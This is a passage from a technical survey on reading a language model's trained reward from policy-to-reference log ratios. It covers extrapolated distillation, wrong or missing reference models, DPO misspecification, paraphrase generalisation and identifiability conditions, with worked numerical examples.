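| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics, larger teacher | 42.6 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, code | 62.6 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
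| Fang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 27.6 | 32.1 | 77.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | 14.2 | 20.0 | 34.7 |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 38.9 | 33.8 | 78.4 |
| Li and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | 52.9 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 59.2 | 48.8 | 65.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
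| Li and colleagues | Phi-4-mini, mathematics | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.0 |

Amplification beat plain distillation in eight of the 13 rows and beat the teacher in three. All three of those students were Qwen3-4B models learning from a copy of themselves that reinforcement learning had greatly improved. The gain for Llama-3.2-3B is less than it seems, because the student had scored 7.0 before any distillation. (With a larger teacher, the result also depends on which model serves as the reference.)

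On R1-Distill-1.5B, ExOPD's accuracy fell from 52.9 at λ = 1 to 49.9 at 1.25 and 46.2 at 2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, because ExOPD estimates each update from one sampled token and the variance of the amplified part grows with (λ − 1)². They measured a total variance 12.6 times as high at λ = 2 as at λ = 1. Their alternative applies the same extrapolation to the model's internal activations, which they can calculate without sampling the next token. Its average score was above the teacher's for all four models, but for three the margin was within normal variation between runs.

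Noise makes a target harder to reach, but a large λ can also make the target itself worse, by turning a rare error of the teacher into a common one. Suppose that, through an accident of training, the teacher gives a strange token a probability of one in a thousand, while the reference gives it one in a million, and that both give all other tokens the same relative probabilities. The target probability of the strange token is then 0.6% at λ = 1.25, 3% at λ = 1.5 and 50% at λ = 2.

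Fang and colleagues trace the problem to the scale of the log ratios, which varies from token to token, so the same λ moves the target much further at some tokens than at others. They limit the KL divergence between the target and the teacher at every token. Where the target reaches this limit, multiplying the log ratios by a positive number no longer changes it.

Their method scored 47.2, 22.3 and 46.3 in the three settings, compared with 32.1, 20.0 and 33.8 for ExOPD. The limit accounts for only part of the improvement, since removing it in the first setting lowered the score by 3.9 points. The method also uses a different loss and, where possible, a second direction of extrapolation. Each result comes from a single training run. Looser limits worked better in the third setting, so developers still have to find a suitable limit by trial.

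Sun and colleagues found that the best fixed λ depends on the task: 1.25 for mathematics and 1.5 for code. Their method chooses λ separately for each token, with values close to 1 where the student and teacher disagree and up to 2 where they agree. The average λ in the mathematics run rose from 1.48 early in training to 1.85 at the end. The final scores were 47.7 for mathematics and 63.5 for code, about the same as with the best fixed λ for each. Without the adjustment for disagreement, the mathematics score dropped to 43.4.

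As with the weighted log ratios of Wang and colleagues, if λ varies between tokens, the student learns from a new reward, not just a rescaled one. Two responses that have equal implicit reward under the teacher can then receive different totals.

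## When the log ratio is not the reward that was trained

A log ratio reveals the trained reward, up to offset, shaping and scale, only if the policy is exactly optimal for that reward and the reference is the one used in training. But we can compute an implicit reward for any policy whose responses are all possible under the reference, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the policy is then optimal for that implicit reward. The log ratio of any two models with the same possible responses therefore defines a reward for which one model is optimal with the other as reference, even if neither was trained from the other.

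Collecting more data of the same kind, such as further comparisons or samples, reduces estimation error. It does not resolve non-identifiability, because several rewards still fit the data equally well. It also does not correct a false assumption, such as a wrong reference, but in that case the result is a single, wrong answer.

### The wrong reference

Suppose that an auditor uses π_wrong in place of π_ref. Adding and subtracting log π_ref gives

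β log [π(y|x)/π_wrong(y|x)] = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log [π_ref(y|x)/π_wrong(y|x)]

The last term, the error, is itself the implicit reward for which π_ref is the best policy starting from π_wrong. For example, if the auditor mistakenly uses a checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning, the score mixes the effects of that fine-tuning with those of the later reward.

The error varies across responses, so it doesn't cancel when we compare two answers to the same prompt. It could be a prompt offset only if π_ref/π_wrong were the same for every response, but then the two references would be identical, because both sets of probabilities sum to one.

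In the four-response example, the true reference is uniform. Suppose β = 1 and the auditor instead uses the reference that gives aa probability 0.7 and each other response 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Score with true reference | Error | Score with wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.386 | 0.693 | −1.030 | −0.336 |
| ab | 0.693 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| ba | 0 | −0.693 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
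| bb | 0 | −0.693 | 0.916 | 0.223 |

The best response now has the lowest score. Querying the models again would return the same scores, so the discrepancy comes from a different reward rather than from measurement noise.

Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when distilling a large teacher into a smaller student. Their default reference was the student's starting model, although the teacher had been trained from a different one. They call the resulting reward "noisier", and they propose a "reward correction" that adds

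log [π_student base/π_teacher base]

to the teacher's log ratio. This cancels the student's starting model and puts the teacher's own in its place.

The reference cancels out in plain distillation. When the developers multiply the reward by λ, however, the student is trained to match the teacher and also receives λ − 1 times the log ratio as a reward. At λ = 1.25, a quarter of the reference error therefore enters the student's target.

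Yang and colleagues tested the correction with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and two versions of Qwen3-4B as teachers, one trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other on code. The correction improved the average score in both cases. They couldn't test it with their 30-billion-parameter teacher because they had no access to the version from before its reinforcement learning. With that teacher, the uncorrected reward had still beaten plain distillation, so a reward computed from the wrong reference can be useful for training even if it isn't the reward the teacher learned.

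### Scoring without a reference

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models lose confidence when prompts contain typos or responses change format. For DPO models whose reference model is unavailable, it sets π_ref(y|x) to 1. The score becomes β log π(y|x), which is the implicit reward plus β log π_ref(y|x). Compared with the implicit reward, this score favors responses that are more probable under the reference model.

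Setting the reference to 1 also differs from assuming a uniform reference, unless all responses have the same length. A reference that picked uniformly from 50,257 tokens would have a log-probability of −10.8 per token, so leaving it out would penalise long responses.

Suppose that the reference in the example gives ba a probability of 0.7 and each other response 0.1. With the original rewards and β = 1, the optimal policy gives aa, ab, ba and bb probabilities of 0.286, 0.143, 0.5 and 0.071. The policy's most probable response is ba, which earns nothing. In general, the better of two responses becomes the more probable one only if

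r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) > β log [π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)]

Here the reward gap between aa and ba is 1.386, but the right-hand side is ln 7, or 1.946. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this condition as an assumption hidden in DPO's derivation. But the inversion formula doesn't need it. The log ratios of aa and ba are 1.050 and −0.336, and their difference, 1.386, equals the reward gap. Without the condition, though, a high probability doesn't necessarily mean a high reward.

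The two readings often disagree in trained models. *SimPO* (2024) reports that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs, which is no better than chance.

*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of response pairs with subtle differences in correctness or safety, directly tests the effect of the reference model. It uses models trained from tulu-2-13b with DPO on four datasets, and scores responses with and without tulu-2-13b as the reference. It also tests explicit reward models trained on the same data.

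| Training data | DPO without reference | Explicit reward model | DPO with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The DPO models beat the explicit ones on all four datasets with the reference, but without it they came last and scored below chance twice. A reader who saw only the first column might conclude that DPO had taught these models almost nothing. Ten DPO models on the earlier *RewardBench* (2024) also did clearly worse without their references. For some models, the developers had not documented which reference they used.

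The failures above come from training with one formula and scoring with another. Leaving out the reference model can be harmless if developers also leave it out of training, as Yuan and colleagues did in one version of their process rewards. The training loss then fits β log π to the labels, so developers score with the same quantity they trained.

### Policies that stop short of the optimum

Even with the right reference, the log ratio can be misleading if training stops short of the optimum, as it did at first in Ziegler and colleagues' test with a known reward. Stopping early sometimes only shrinks the log ratios, which looks like a larger β, but ordinary gradient steps can also change their order.

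Consider a policy with one adjustable logit per response. The first gradient step changes each logit in proportion to

π_ref(y|x) · (r(x, y) − average reward)

The KL penalty has no effect on this step because its gradient is zero at the reference. With a uniform reference, the changes are proportional to the rewards, apart from a constant, so a small step looks like a larger β. With the reference that favours ba, the average reward is 0.208, and the changes for aa, ab, ba and bb are 0.118, 0.049, −0.146 and −0.021 times the step size. The implicit reward of ba falls below that of bb, although both responses earn zero, and this false gap is almost as large as the true gap between aa and bb.

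This happens because common responses contribute more to the gradient, so their probabilities change sooner. Further training would remove the distortion, but querying the unfinished model more times would not.

If training has no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-reward response, which is aa in the example. The log ratio of aa is then 1.386, and those of the other responses are minus infinity. No finite reward with a positive β has this optimum, because exp(r/β) is never zero. The optimum depends only on which response is best, not on the order of the others, so far more rewards share it than when there is a KL penalty.

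In practice, training ends before the other probabilities reach zero, and the log ratios stay finite. But their size then depends on how long training lasted. Under an idealised update called the natural policy gradient, each step adds the reward times a step size η to the log-probability of each response, before renormalisation. After t steps, the policy is

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(t · η · r(x, y))

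This is the optimal policy for a KL coefficient of 1/(t · η), although the developers used no penalty. With the uniform reference, t · η = 1 gives the original example, and t · η = 10 makes aa 99.9% probable. Someone who assumed β = 1 would conclude that the second developer's rewards were ten times as large as the first's. There is no true β in this case, because the apparent coefficient depends only on the amount of training.

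### When the model cannot express the reward

The theorem that every reward has a matching policy assumes that a policy can assign any probability to any response. A real network has fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so it can represent only some policies, and therefore only some implicit rewards.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove what DPO does when the true reward is not among them. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, it finds the implicit reward that minimises

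Σ n(y, y′) · KL(true choice probabilities ‖ predicted choice probabilities)

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(y, y′) is the number of times annotators compared the two. They describe this as a projection, because it replaces the true reward with the nearest one that the model can express. The counts determine what "nearest" means.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single parameter θ. The probabilities of the responses are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, the reference, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. With β = 1, two sets of counts lead to opposite results:

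| Comparisons of 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3 | θ after DPO | Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

In the first row, most comparisons show that response 1 is better than response 3. The model can fit them only by raising θ, which also lowers the probability of response 2, the best one, so training leaves the policy worse than the reference. Multiplying all the counts by a million would not change this result, because only their proportions matter.

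This failure occurs because the model is misspecified, meaning that the correct reward gaps lie outside the set it can express. Estimation error and non-identifiability do not explain the failure. The comparisons connect all three responses, so the choice probabilities determine every reward gap, and an explicit model with a free score for each response would recover them.

Restricting the model also makes more rewards share the same best policy. When β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference, a reward affects the best policy only through one number per parameter, the rate at which the average reward changes with that parameter. Two rewards with the same numbers have the same best policy. Gopalan and colleagues say that such rewards differ by an element of a null space, meaning a change in reward whose average stays essentially the same under any small adjustment of the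 parameters.

In the example, raising θ slightly makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely by the same amount, while the probability of response 3 barely changes. So only the difference between the first two rewards matters. Rewards of (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 10) lead to the same policy, even though response 2 is best under the first and response 3 is best under the second. For a model that can express every policy, the null space contains only prompt offsets.

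Near the reference, the implicit reward is the member of this larger class with the smallest average square under the reference policy. In this example it is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right gap between responses 1 and 2 but ranks response 3 above response 1, contrary to the true rewards. This reversal is due to non-identifiability, since it occurs even if reinforcement learning has found the best policy that the model can express.

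The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free number to the score of each training response and penalises any departure of these numbers from the null space. The loss can then fit the comparisons without pulling the policy away from its optimum. The tests covered three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, with training data either from the same source as the benchmark or from a different one. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all 12 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on one dataset and tested on RewardBench 2, the gain over the starting model was 32.4% with AuxDPO and 14.3% with DPO.

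These tests ranked responses by the trained model's own outputs, without subtracting the reference, so they don't show that AuxDPO's implicit rewards are closer to the true ones. It is also unclear how far the three-response example applies to large networks, which can often fit nearly all their training pairs. For those networks, limited expressiveness may matter mainly for how they score new responses.

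*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates these limits from the effects of too little data. With unlimited data, if the policy model is too limited but the reward model is not, training an explicit reward model and then a policy finds the best available policy, while DPO may not. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does better. Gathering fresh comparisons during DPO training does not always close the gap in the first case, even with a sampling scheme designed for the purpose.

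They then consider models that can express the right answer but are trained on only n comparisons. In their construction, the reward depends on k of d features. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while reward learning that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most order √((k log d)/n). Both bounds fall towards zero as n grows, so this is a case of estimation error.

### Responses that are rare or impossible

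If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy, whatever the response's reward. The log ratio is then the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined, and no amount of data from the two models can constrain the reward. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so exact zeros come mainly from rounding or from sampling software that blocks unlikely tokens.

A response with tiny but positive probability has a well-defined log ratio, but training may have had almost no influence on it. Suppose the response has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and a reward of 10, with β = 1 and Z close to 1. The optimal policy would raise its probability about 22,000-fold, to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. If training left the probability at 10⁻¹² instead, the objective would be only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ below its maximum. Training that samples from the policy would almost never sample this response,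 so its log ratio would mostly reflect side effects of updates on other text.

How the auditor measures the models also matters. Log-probabilities give the ratio exactly, even for rare responses. If the auditor has only samples, as in the method of Beigi and colleagues, there is estimation error as well, which more samples would reduce. They would not correct a probability that training itself never brought to the optimum. (Christian and colleagues' weighting of log ratios by probability limits the influence of such tokens.)

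Good coverage, meaning that the reference gives every relevant response a reasonable probability, is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Gopalan and colleagues point out that in the three-response example, DPO can reverse the order of the best two responses even though the reference gives each response a probability of 1/3.

### Why paraphrases can reverse the ranking

Preference data leave most responses unlabelled, so a reward model has to generalise. Explicit and implicit reward models can fit the same comparisons perfectly and still disagree on other responses. Razin and colleagues studied this in a small experiment with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers expressing agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four expressing disagreement. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, starting both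 kinds from the same four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the answers were paraphrased, for example as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still right every time. The implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so training had reversed their ranking of the paraphrases.

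The cause is how an update spreads to other responses. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole response, so if "yes" and "certainly" have similar representations, raising the reward of one also raises the reward of the other. An implicit reward model depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. These sum to one in any given context, so raising the probability of "yes" can lower the probability of "certainly".

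For a preferred response, the researchers' formula assigns a coefficient to each pairing of a token from the training response with a token from the new response. When the tokens differ, the coefficient is the overlap of the two next-token distributions minus the probability of each token in the other's context. Suppose both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.4, with the rest spread over many tokens. The overlap is about 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41, so the coefficient for "yes" and "certainly" is about 0.41 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.49. If the contexts have similar representations, training on "yes" lowers the reward of "certainly".

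They also prove a result for a simple limiting case, in which internal representations are fixed and responses are single tokens. An implicit model's accuracy on pairs of tokens it never saw in training stays at exactly 50%, because training never changes the gap between those tokens' rewards. An explicit model can rank such tokens correctly if their representations are suitable.

The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy.

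| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
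| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues do not establish why the implicit models did better after the move from chat to mathematics and code. The *RM-Bench* results show that the explicit models do not always lead on ordinary chat examples.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them. Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they must learn both. An implicit model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If that probability starts out negligible, it can stay so, as it did in their test with Hamiltonian cycles.

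The researchers also ruled out two other explanations for the gap. They trained explicit models on the network's representations at every token, as implicit models use, instead of only the final one. They also trained implicit models without a reference. The gap remained in both cases.

In the agreement experiment, further comparisons of the same eight answers would not help, because they give no direct information about how to rank "certainly" and "nope". The data do not identify that ranking, so the form of the model determines it. Comparisons that include paraphrases would provide that information. The lower accuracy on new chat examples is at least partly due to estimation error, which more varied comparisons could reduce.

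## Extra information that fixes what the policy leaves open

More data from the same two models can't remove the three freedoms, but other information, such as a second policy trained on the same reward or a few human ratings, sometimes can. The derivations here assume that every policy is optimal for its reward and that the references are correct.

### Two policies trained on one reward

Suppose developers train two policies on the same reward r, the first with coefficient β₁ and the second with β₂. The references may differ too. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the policies' log ratios, each measured against its own reference, the inversion formula gives

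β₁ · ℓ₁(x, y) + β₁ log Z₁(x) = r(x, y) = β₂ · ℓ₂(x, y) + β₂ log Z₂(x)

Subtracting the same equation for another response y′ to the prompt cancels both partition functions:

ℓ₂(x, y) − ℓ₂(x, y′) = (β₁/β₂) · [ℓ₁(x, y) − ℓ₁(x, y′)]

If we plot the second policy's differences against the first's, the points therefore lie on a straight line through the origin with slope β₁/β₂.

In the four-response example, let the first policy be the original one, with a uniform reference and β₁ = 1. The second policy has β₂ = 0.5 and starts from the reference that gives aa probability 0.7 and each other response 0.1.

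| Response | First policy | ℓ₁ | Second policy | ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ relative to ba | ℓ₂ relative to ba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.949 | 0.304 | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0 | 0.034 | −1.082 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| ba | 0.125 | −0.693 | 0.008 | −2.468 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 0.125 | −0.693 | 0.008 | −2.468 | 0 | 0 |

The two policies look very different, but each number in the last column is twice the one before it, because β₁/β₂ = 2.

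If the points don't lie on a straight line, no single reward makes both policies optimal with these references. The developers may have used two different rewards, but a wrong reference or unfinished training could also cause this. The test needs at least three responses to a prompt, since two responses give only one difference and therefore one point. A straight line is less conclusive, because the table would be the same if the second reward were 2r and β₂ were 1. The slope is therefore the ratio of the coefficients only if both rewards have the same scale.

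*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this relation to obtain the policy for a new coefficient β/λ without retraining, using the same formula as ExOPD. Similarly, we could calculate the second policy in the table from the first policy, the second reference and the slope. The second policy therefore adds only the slope to what we can learn about the reward from the first. Prompt offsets, token-level shaping and a common rescaling of r, β₁ and β₂ change neither policy, so all three freedoms remain.

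*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves a lemma that changing the reference from π₀ to π₁ is equivalent to adding β log(π₀/π₁) to the reward. This is the same term that appeared earlier as the error from a wrong reference. Both references are known here, so the term is known too. A new reference therefore reveals little, because the unknown part of the reward stays the same.

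Developers sometimes create the second policy by combining models during generation. *Drift* (2025) describes using the log ratio of a small tuned model and its untuned version as the reward for a different base model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes changing β by mixing the logits of an aligned model and its reference at each token. Like sampling at a lower temperature, mixing at each token only approximates the optimal policy for whole responses, so the plotted points can deviate from the line.

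### Rewards that are either 0 or 1

On mathematics and programming tasks, an automatic checker often gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. The log ratio then takes only two values for each prompt:

correct: 1/β − log Z(x)

wrong: −log Z(x)

The gap between them is 1/β, which reveals the coefficient. The lower value reveals Z(x). If the reference model succeeds with probability p, then

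Z(x) = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β)

p = (Z(x) − 1)/(exp(1/β) − 1)

Suppose that only aa is correct in the example, with a uniform reference and β = 0.5. The optimal policy gives aa a probability of 0.711 and each other response 0.096, so the log ratios are 1.046 and −0.954. An auditor who knows only that rewards are 0 or 1 can recover β, Z and the rewards from these log ratios. The log ratios differ by 1/β, which is 2, so β is 0.5. Z is exp(0.954), or 2.597. The reference's success rate p is then 1.597/6.389, or 0.25, which matches the true rate. Adding log Z to each log ratio and multiplying by β gives the rewards 1 and 0.

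Knowing the two possible rewards thus fixes both the offset and the scale. It doesn't show how the reward was split between tokens, unless the auditor also knows that the checker scored only finished answers. The two values also have to be right. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for any two rewards r₋ and r₊:

β log Z(x) = β log [(1 − p) · exp(r₋/β) + p · exp(r₊/β)]

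The gap between the log ratios is then (r₊ − r₋)/β. If wrong answers had earned −1 in the example, a gap of 2 would mean β is 1. The estimate of p would still be 0.25, because it depends only on the two log ratios and on the policy's probabilities summing to one.

Averaging the inversion formula over the reference's responses gives another expression for the success rate:

p = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

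In the example, this is 0.477 − 0.227 = 0.25. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use the relation during training to find prompts that a model solves about half the time. They train a network to predict Z for each prompt and take β log Z as the estimated success rate. They can drop the KL term because their reference is the policy just before the latest update, and the term's average stayed below 0.004. An auditor comparing a finished model with its original reference can't drop it. In the example, doing so would nearly double the estimate.

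*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference always succeeds or never succeeds on a prompt, the optimal policy for that prompt is the reference itself. Every log ratio is then zero, so the auditor can't distinguish a prompt that the reference always solves from one that it never solves.

The same paper studies pass@k rewards, which count k attempts as a success if at least one is correct. Maximising such a reward with the usual KL penalty gives a gap of k · (1 − p*)^(k−1)/β, where p* is the trained policy's success rate. The gap differs between prompts, and with k = 4 and p* = 0.5 it is half of 1/β. An auditor therefore has to know whether the developers rewarded single attempts or groups of attempts.

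The calculation is partly testable because it also predicts that all correct answers to a prompt have the same log ratio. Optimal training raises their probabilities by the same factor, which preserves their variety. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that real training can instead concentrate probability on a few correct answers when β is small and the network can't express the optimal policy.

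Dymetman's toy problem has three correct and two wrong answers. One imperfect policy succeeds 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% probability. When β is below about 0.064, the training objective favours the second policy. That policy's log ratios differ across the correct answers (−0.69, −1.48 and 1.59), so an auditor would see that the two-value formula doesn't apply.

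### Two discount factors

The policy leaves one number free in the token-level reward for each unfinished text. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general result and show that observing a second agent can remove most of this freedom. The two agents must have the same reward but different discount factors or sufficiently different environments.

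With a discount factor γ, the token-level equation becomes

β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where E averages over the possible next states. (Cao and colleagues use an entropy bonus. Adamczyk and colleagues restate the result with a reference policy.) Suppose that two different rewards both fit both agents' policies. Let w be the difference between the two rewards' soft values for the first agent, and w̃ the same difference for the second agent. The log ratios are fixed, so the difference between the rewards must equal both sides of

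w(s) − γ · E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action. Here γ̃ and Ẽ belong to the second agent. Cao and colleagues call the two settings value-distinguishing if this equation forces w or w̃ to be constant across states. The two rewards can then differ only by a constant.

For text, the equation is easy to solve if the model can end its response at any point. We assume that both agents write text, with γ ≠ γ̃.

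1. The end token leads to a finished response, whose soft value is zero. The equation for this token reduces to w(s) = w̃(s), so w and w̃ are equal for every unfinished text.
2. For any other token, the terms w(s) and w̃(s) now cancel, leaving (γ − γ̃) · w(s′) = 0. Since the discount factors differ, w(s′) must be zero.
3. Every unfinished text except the prompt is the s′ of some earlier token, so w is zero everywhere except possibly at the prompt.

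The two rewards can therefore differ only by the prompt offset, a constant added to the reward of every possible first token. Strictly speaking, text fails the value-distinguishing condition, because w can be nonzero at the prompt and zero elsewhere. This happens because, if an agent leaves a state and can never return, adding a constant to all of that state's rewards doesn't affect its decisions, as a proof in the same paper shows.

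The end token matters because when every response has exactly two tokens, as in the four-response example, a separate constant could still be added to all the second-token rewards without changing the optimal policy under either of two discount factors. The two discount factors would, however, distinguish the three token rewards in the earlier table, which all have the same optimal policy without discounting. The next table gives the probability that the optimal policy starts with "a".

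| Token rewards | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the end | 75% | 63% |
| Reward of ln 2 per "a" | 75% | 71% |
| β × log ratio | 75% | 75% |

With the end-only reward, discounting halves the second token's influence on the choice of the first. The log-ratio reward has a soft value of zero after either first token, so discounting does not affect that choice.

Standard training does not provide a second discount factor. The usual objective sums the reward and KL penalty over a complete response without discounting, so γ and γ̃ are both 1 and the equation in step 2 holds for any w. Even if developers trained a second model with γ̃ = 0.99, solving for the soft values would mean dividing by 0.01, which would magnify errors in the log ratios about a hundredfold.

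A different environment is also hard to find, because the effect of writing a token is always to add it to the text. A length limit is one exception. From a model trained with the same token rewards but forced to stop after one token, we could learn how the rewards of first tokens differ, but nothing about the rewards of later tokens.

A record of the training method is often more useful than a second model. If an explicit reward model scored only complete responses, every token before the last received zero reward, so the record shows how the reward was split between tokens without any further training.

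### More experts and simpler rewards

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the condition into a test a computer can run. They write the equations for all states and actions as a matrix and calculate its rank, the number of independent equations. With two experts and |S| states, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. The test extends to any number of experts.

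Such a matrix would be far too large for a language model, but one of their negative results still applies. If part of the state is exogenous, meaning the agent's actions don't affect it, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant. A prompt is exogenous because nothing the model writes changes it, so adding more policies can't reveal how the offsets of different prompts compare.

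Rolland and colleagues also show that a recovered reward can lead to optimal behavior in a new environment without being fully identified. In one simulation, an agent crosses a grid while wind, the exogenous variable, pushes it around. Observing up to four experts under different wind conditions narrowed down the reward, but adding more experts did not narrow it further. The reward was still not identified, but an agent trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally under a new distribution of winds. In general, a recovered reward is sufficient for training an agent in a new environment if observing an expert there would not rule out any more rewards.

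Another option is to assume that the reward has a simple form, such as a weighted sum of known features. The researchers tested this on a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states and an exogenous productivity level. Two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment raised the rank to 803, which was enough to recover the reward exactly, including its constant.

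The same assumption can determine prompt offsets for text. In the four-response example, let the feature φ be the number of times "a" appears before the first "b", so that φ is 2, 1, 0 and 0. If the reward is w · φ, each extra "a" adds w/β to the log ratio. The observed log ratios rise by 0.693 per "a", so with β = 1 the weight w is 0.693. A response with φ = 0 must have a reward of 0, so the auditor recovers the original rewards by adding 0.693 to every log ratio.

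But the auditor can test only part of this assumption from the policy. If the log ratios didn't rise in equal steps, the auditor would know that the reward was not a multiple of φ. If the developers had used w · φ + 3, however, the log ratios would be unchanged, and the auditor would report an offset that was wrong by 3. Under the theorem in Rolland and colleagues, the reward is likewise identified only up to a constant if some combination of the features equals 1 everywhere.

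### Conventions that only pick a representative

Economists often identify rewards by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, this anchor action is replacing the engine. Kang proves that the anchor's reward in each state, along with the transitions and the discount factor, determines all the other rewards.

In text, the end token could serve as the anchor. If its reward is zero in every state, the token-level equation gives V(s) = −β log [π(end|s)/π_ref(end|s)], which then determines the rewards of all other tokens. Kang calls this assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, because every policy is compatible with it. But the assumption may not match how the model was trained, since the whole reward is assigned to the end token when a reward model scores complete responses.

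*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* generalises the anchor by fixing the average reward in each state, weighted by any chosen policy. If a whole response counts as one action and β = 1, the following conventions all give valid rewards for the example's policy.

| Convention | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
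| Average of zero under the reference | 0.866 | 0.173 | −0.520 | −0.520 |
| Reward of zero for aa | 0 | −0.693 | −1.386 | −1.386 |

These conventions add no knowledge about the reward that the developers used, but the same kind of equation does if its right-hand side is measured. Suppose an auditor obtains rewards for a sample of the reference's responses and finds an average of 0.520. Adding 0.520 to the second row gives the true rewards, 1.386, 0.693, 0 and 0. The paper suggests using auxiliary data in this way.

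When a convention selects one of the rewards that fit a policy, more data about the policy can't show whether it is the true one. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) select a reward with a least-squares criterion and prove bounds on the error in estimating it from an expert's behaviour. They call it a canonical representative and say that selecting it doesn't remove the ambiguity. With more observations, the estimate approaches that representative, which may be far from the reward the expert pursued.

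A convention is safe in calculations where every compatible reward gives the same answer. *Efficient Inference* proves this for the difference in value between two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. It is generally not true if either changes. For example, in the table of discount factors, three compatible rewards lead to three different policies when γ is 0.5.

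### Ratings and comparisons across prompts

The reward for a whole response is β · ℓ(x, y) + β log Z(x), so an auditor who has the log ratios for n prompts lacks only β and one offset per prompt. The auditor can calculate these n + 1 numbers from the exact rewards of two responses to one prompt, which must have different log ratios, and one response to each remaining prompt. In the example, the rewards of 1.386 for aa and 0 for ba differ by as much as the log ratios do, so β is 1 and the offset is 0.693.

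Scores from the developers' own reward model can be exact in this sense. Human ratings are noisier, and they measure what people think of a response, which may differ from what the reward model scored. A model trained with DPO on comparisons within prompts never had a trained offset, so ratings would give it a new one instead of recovering an old one. (Training on quantile rewards or average ratings, described earlier, builds a meaningful zero in from the start.)

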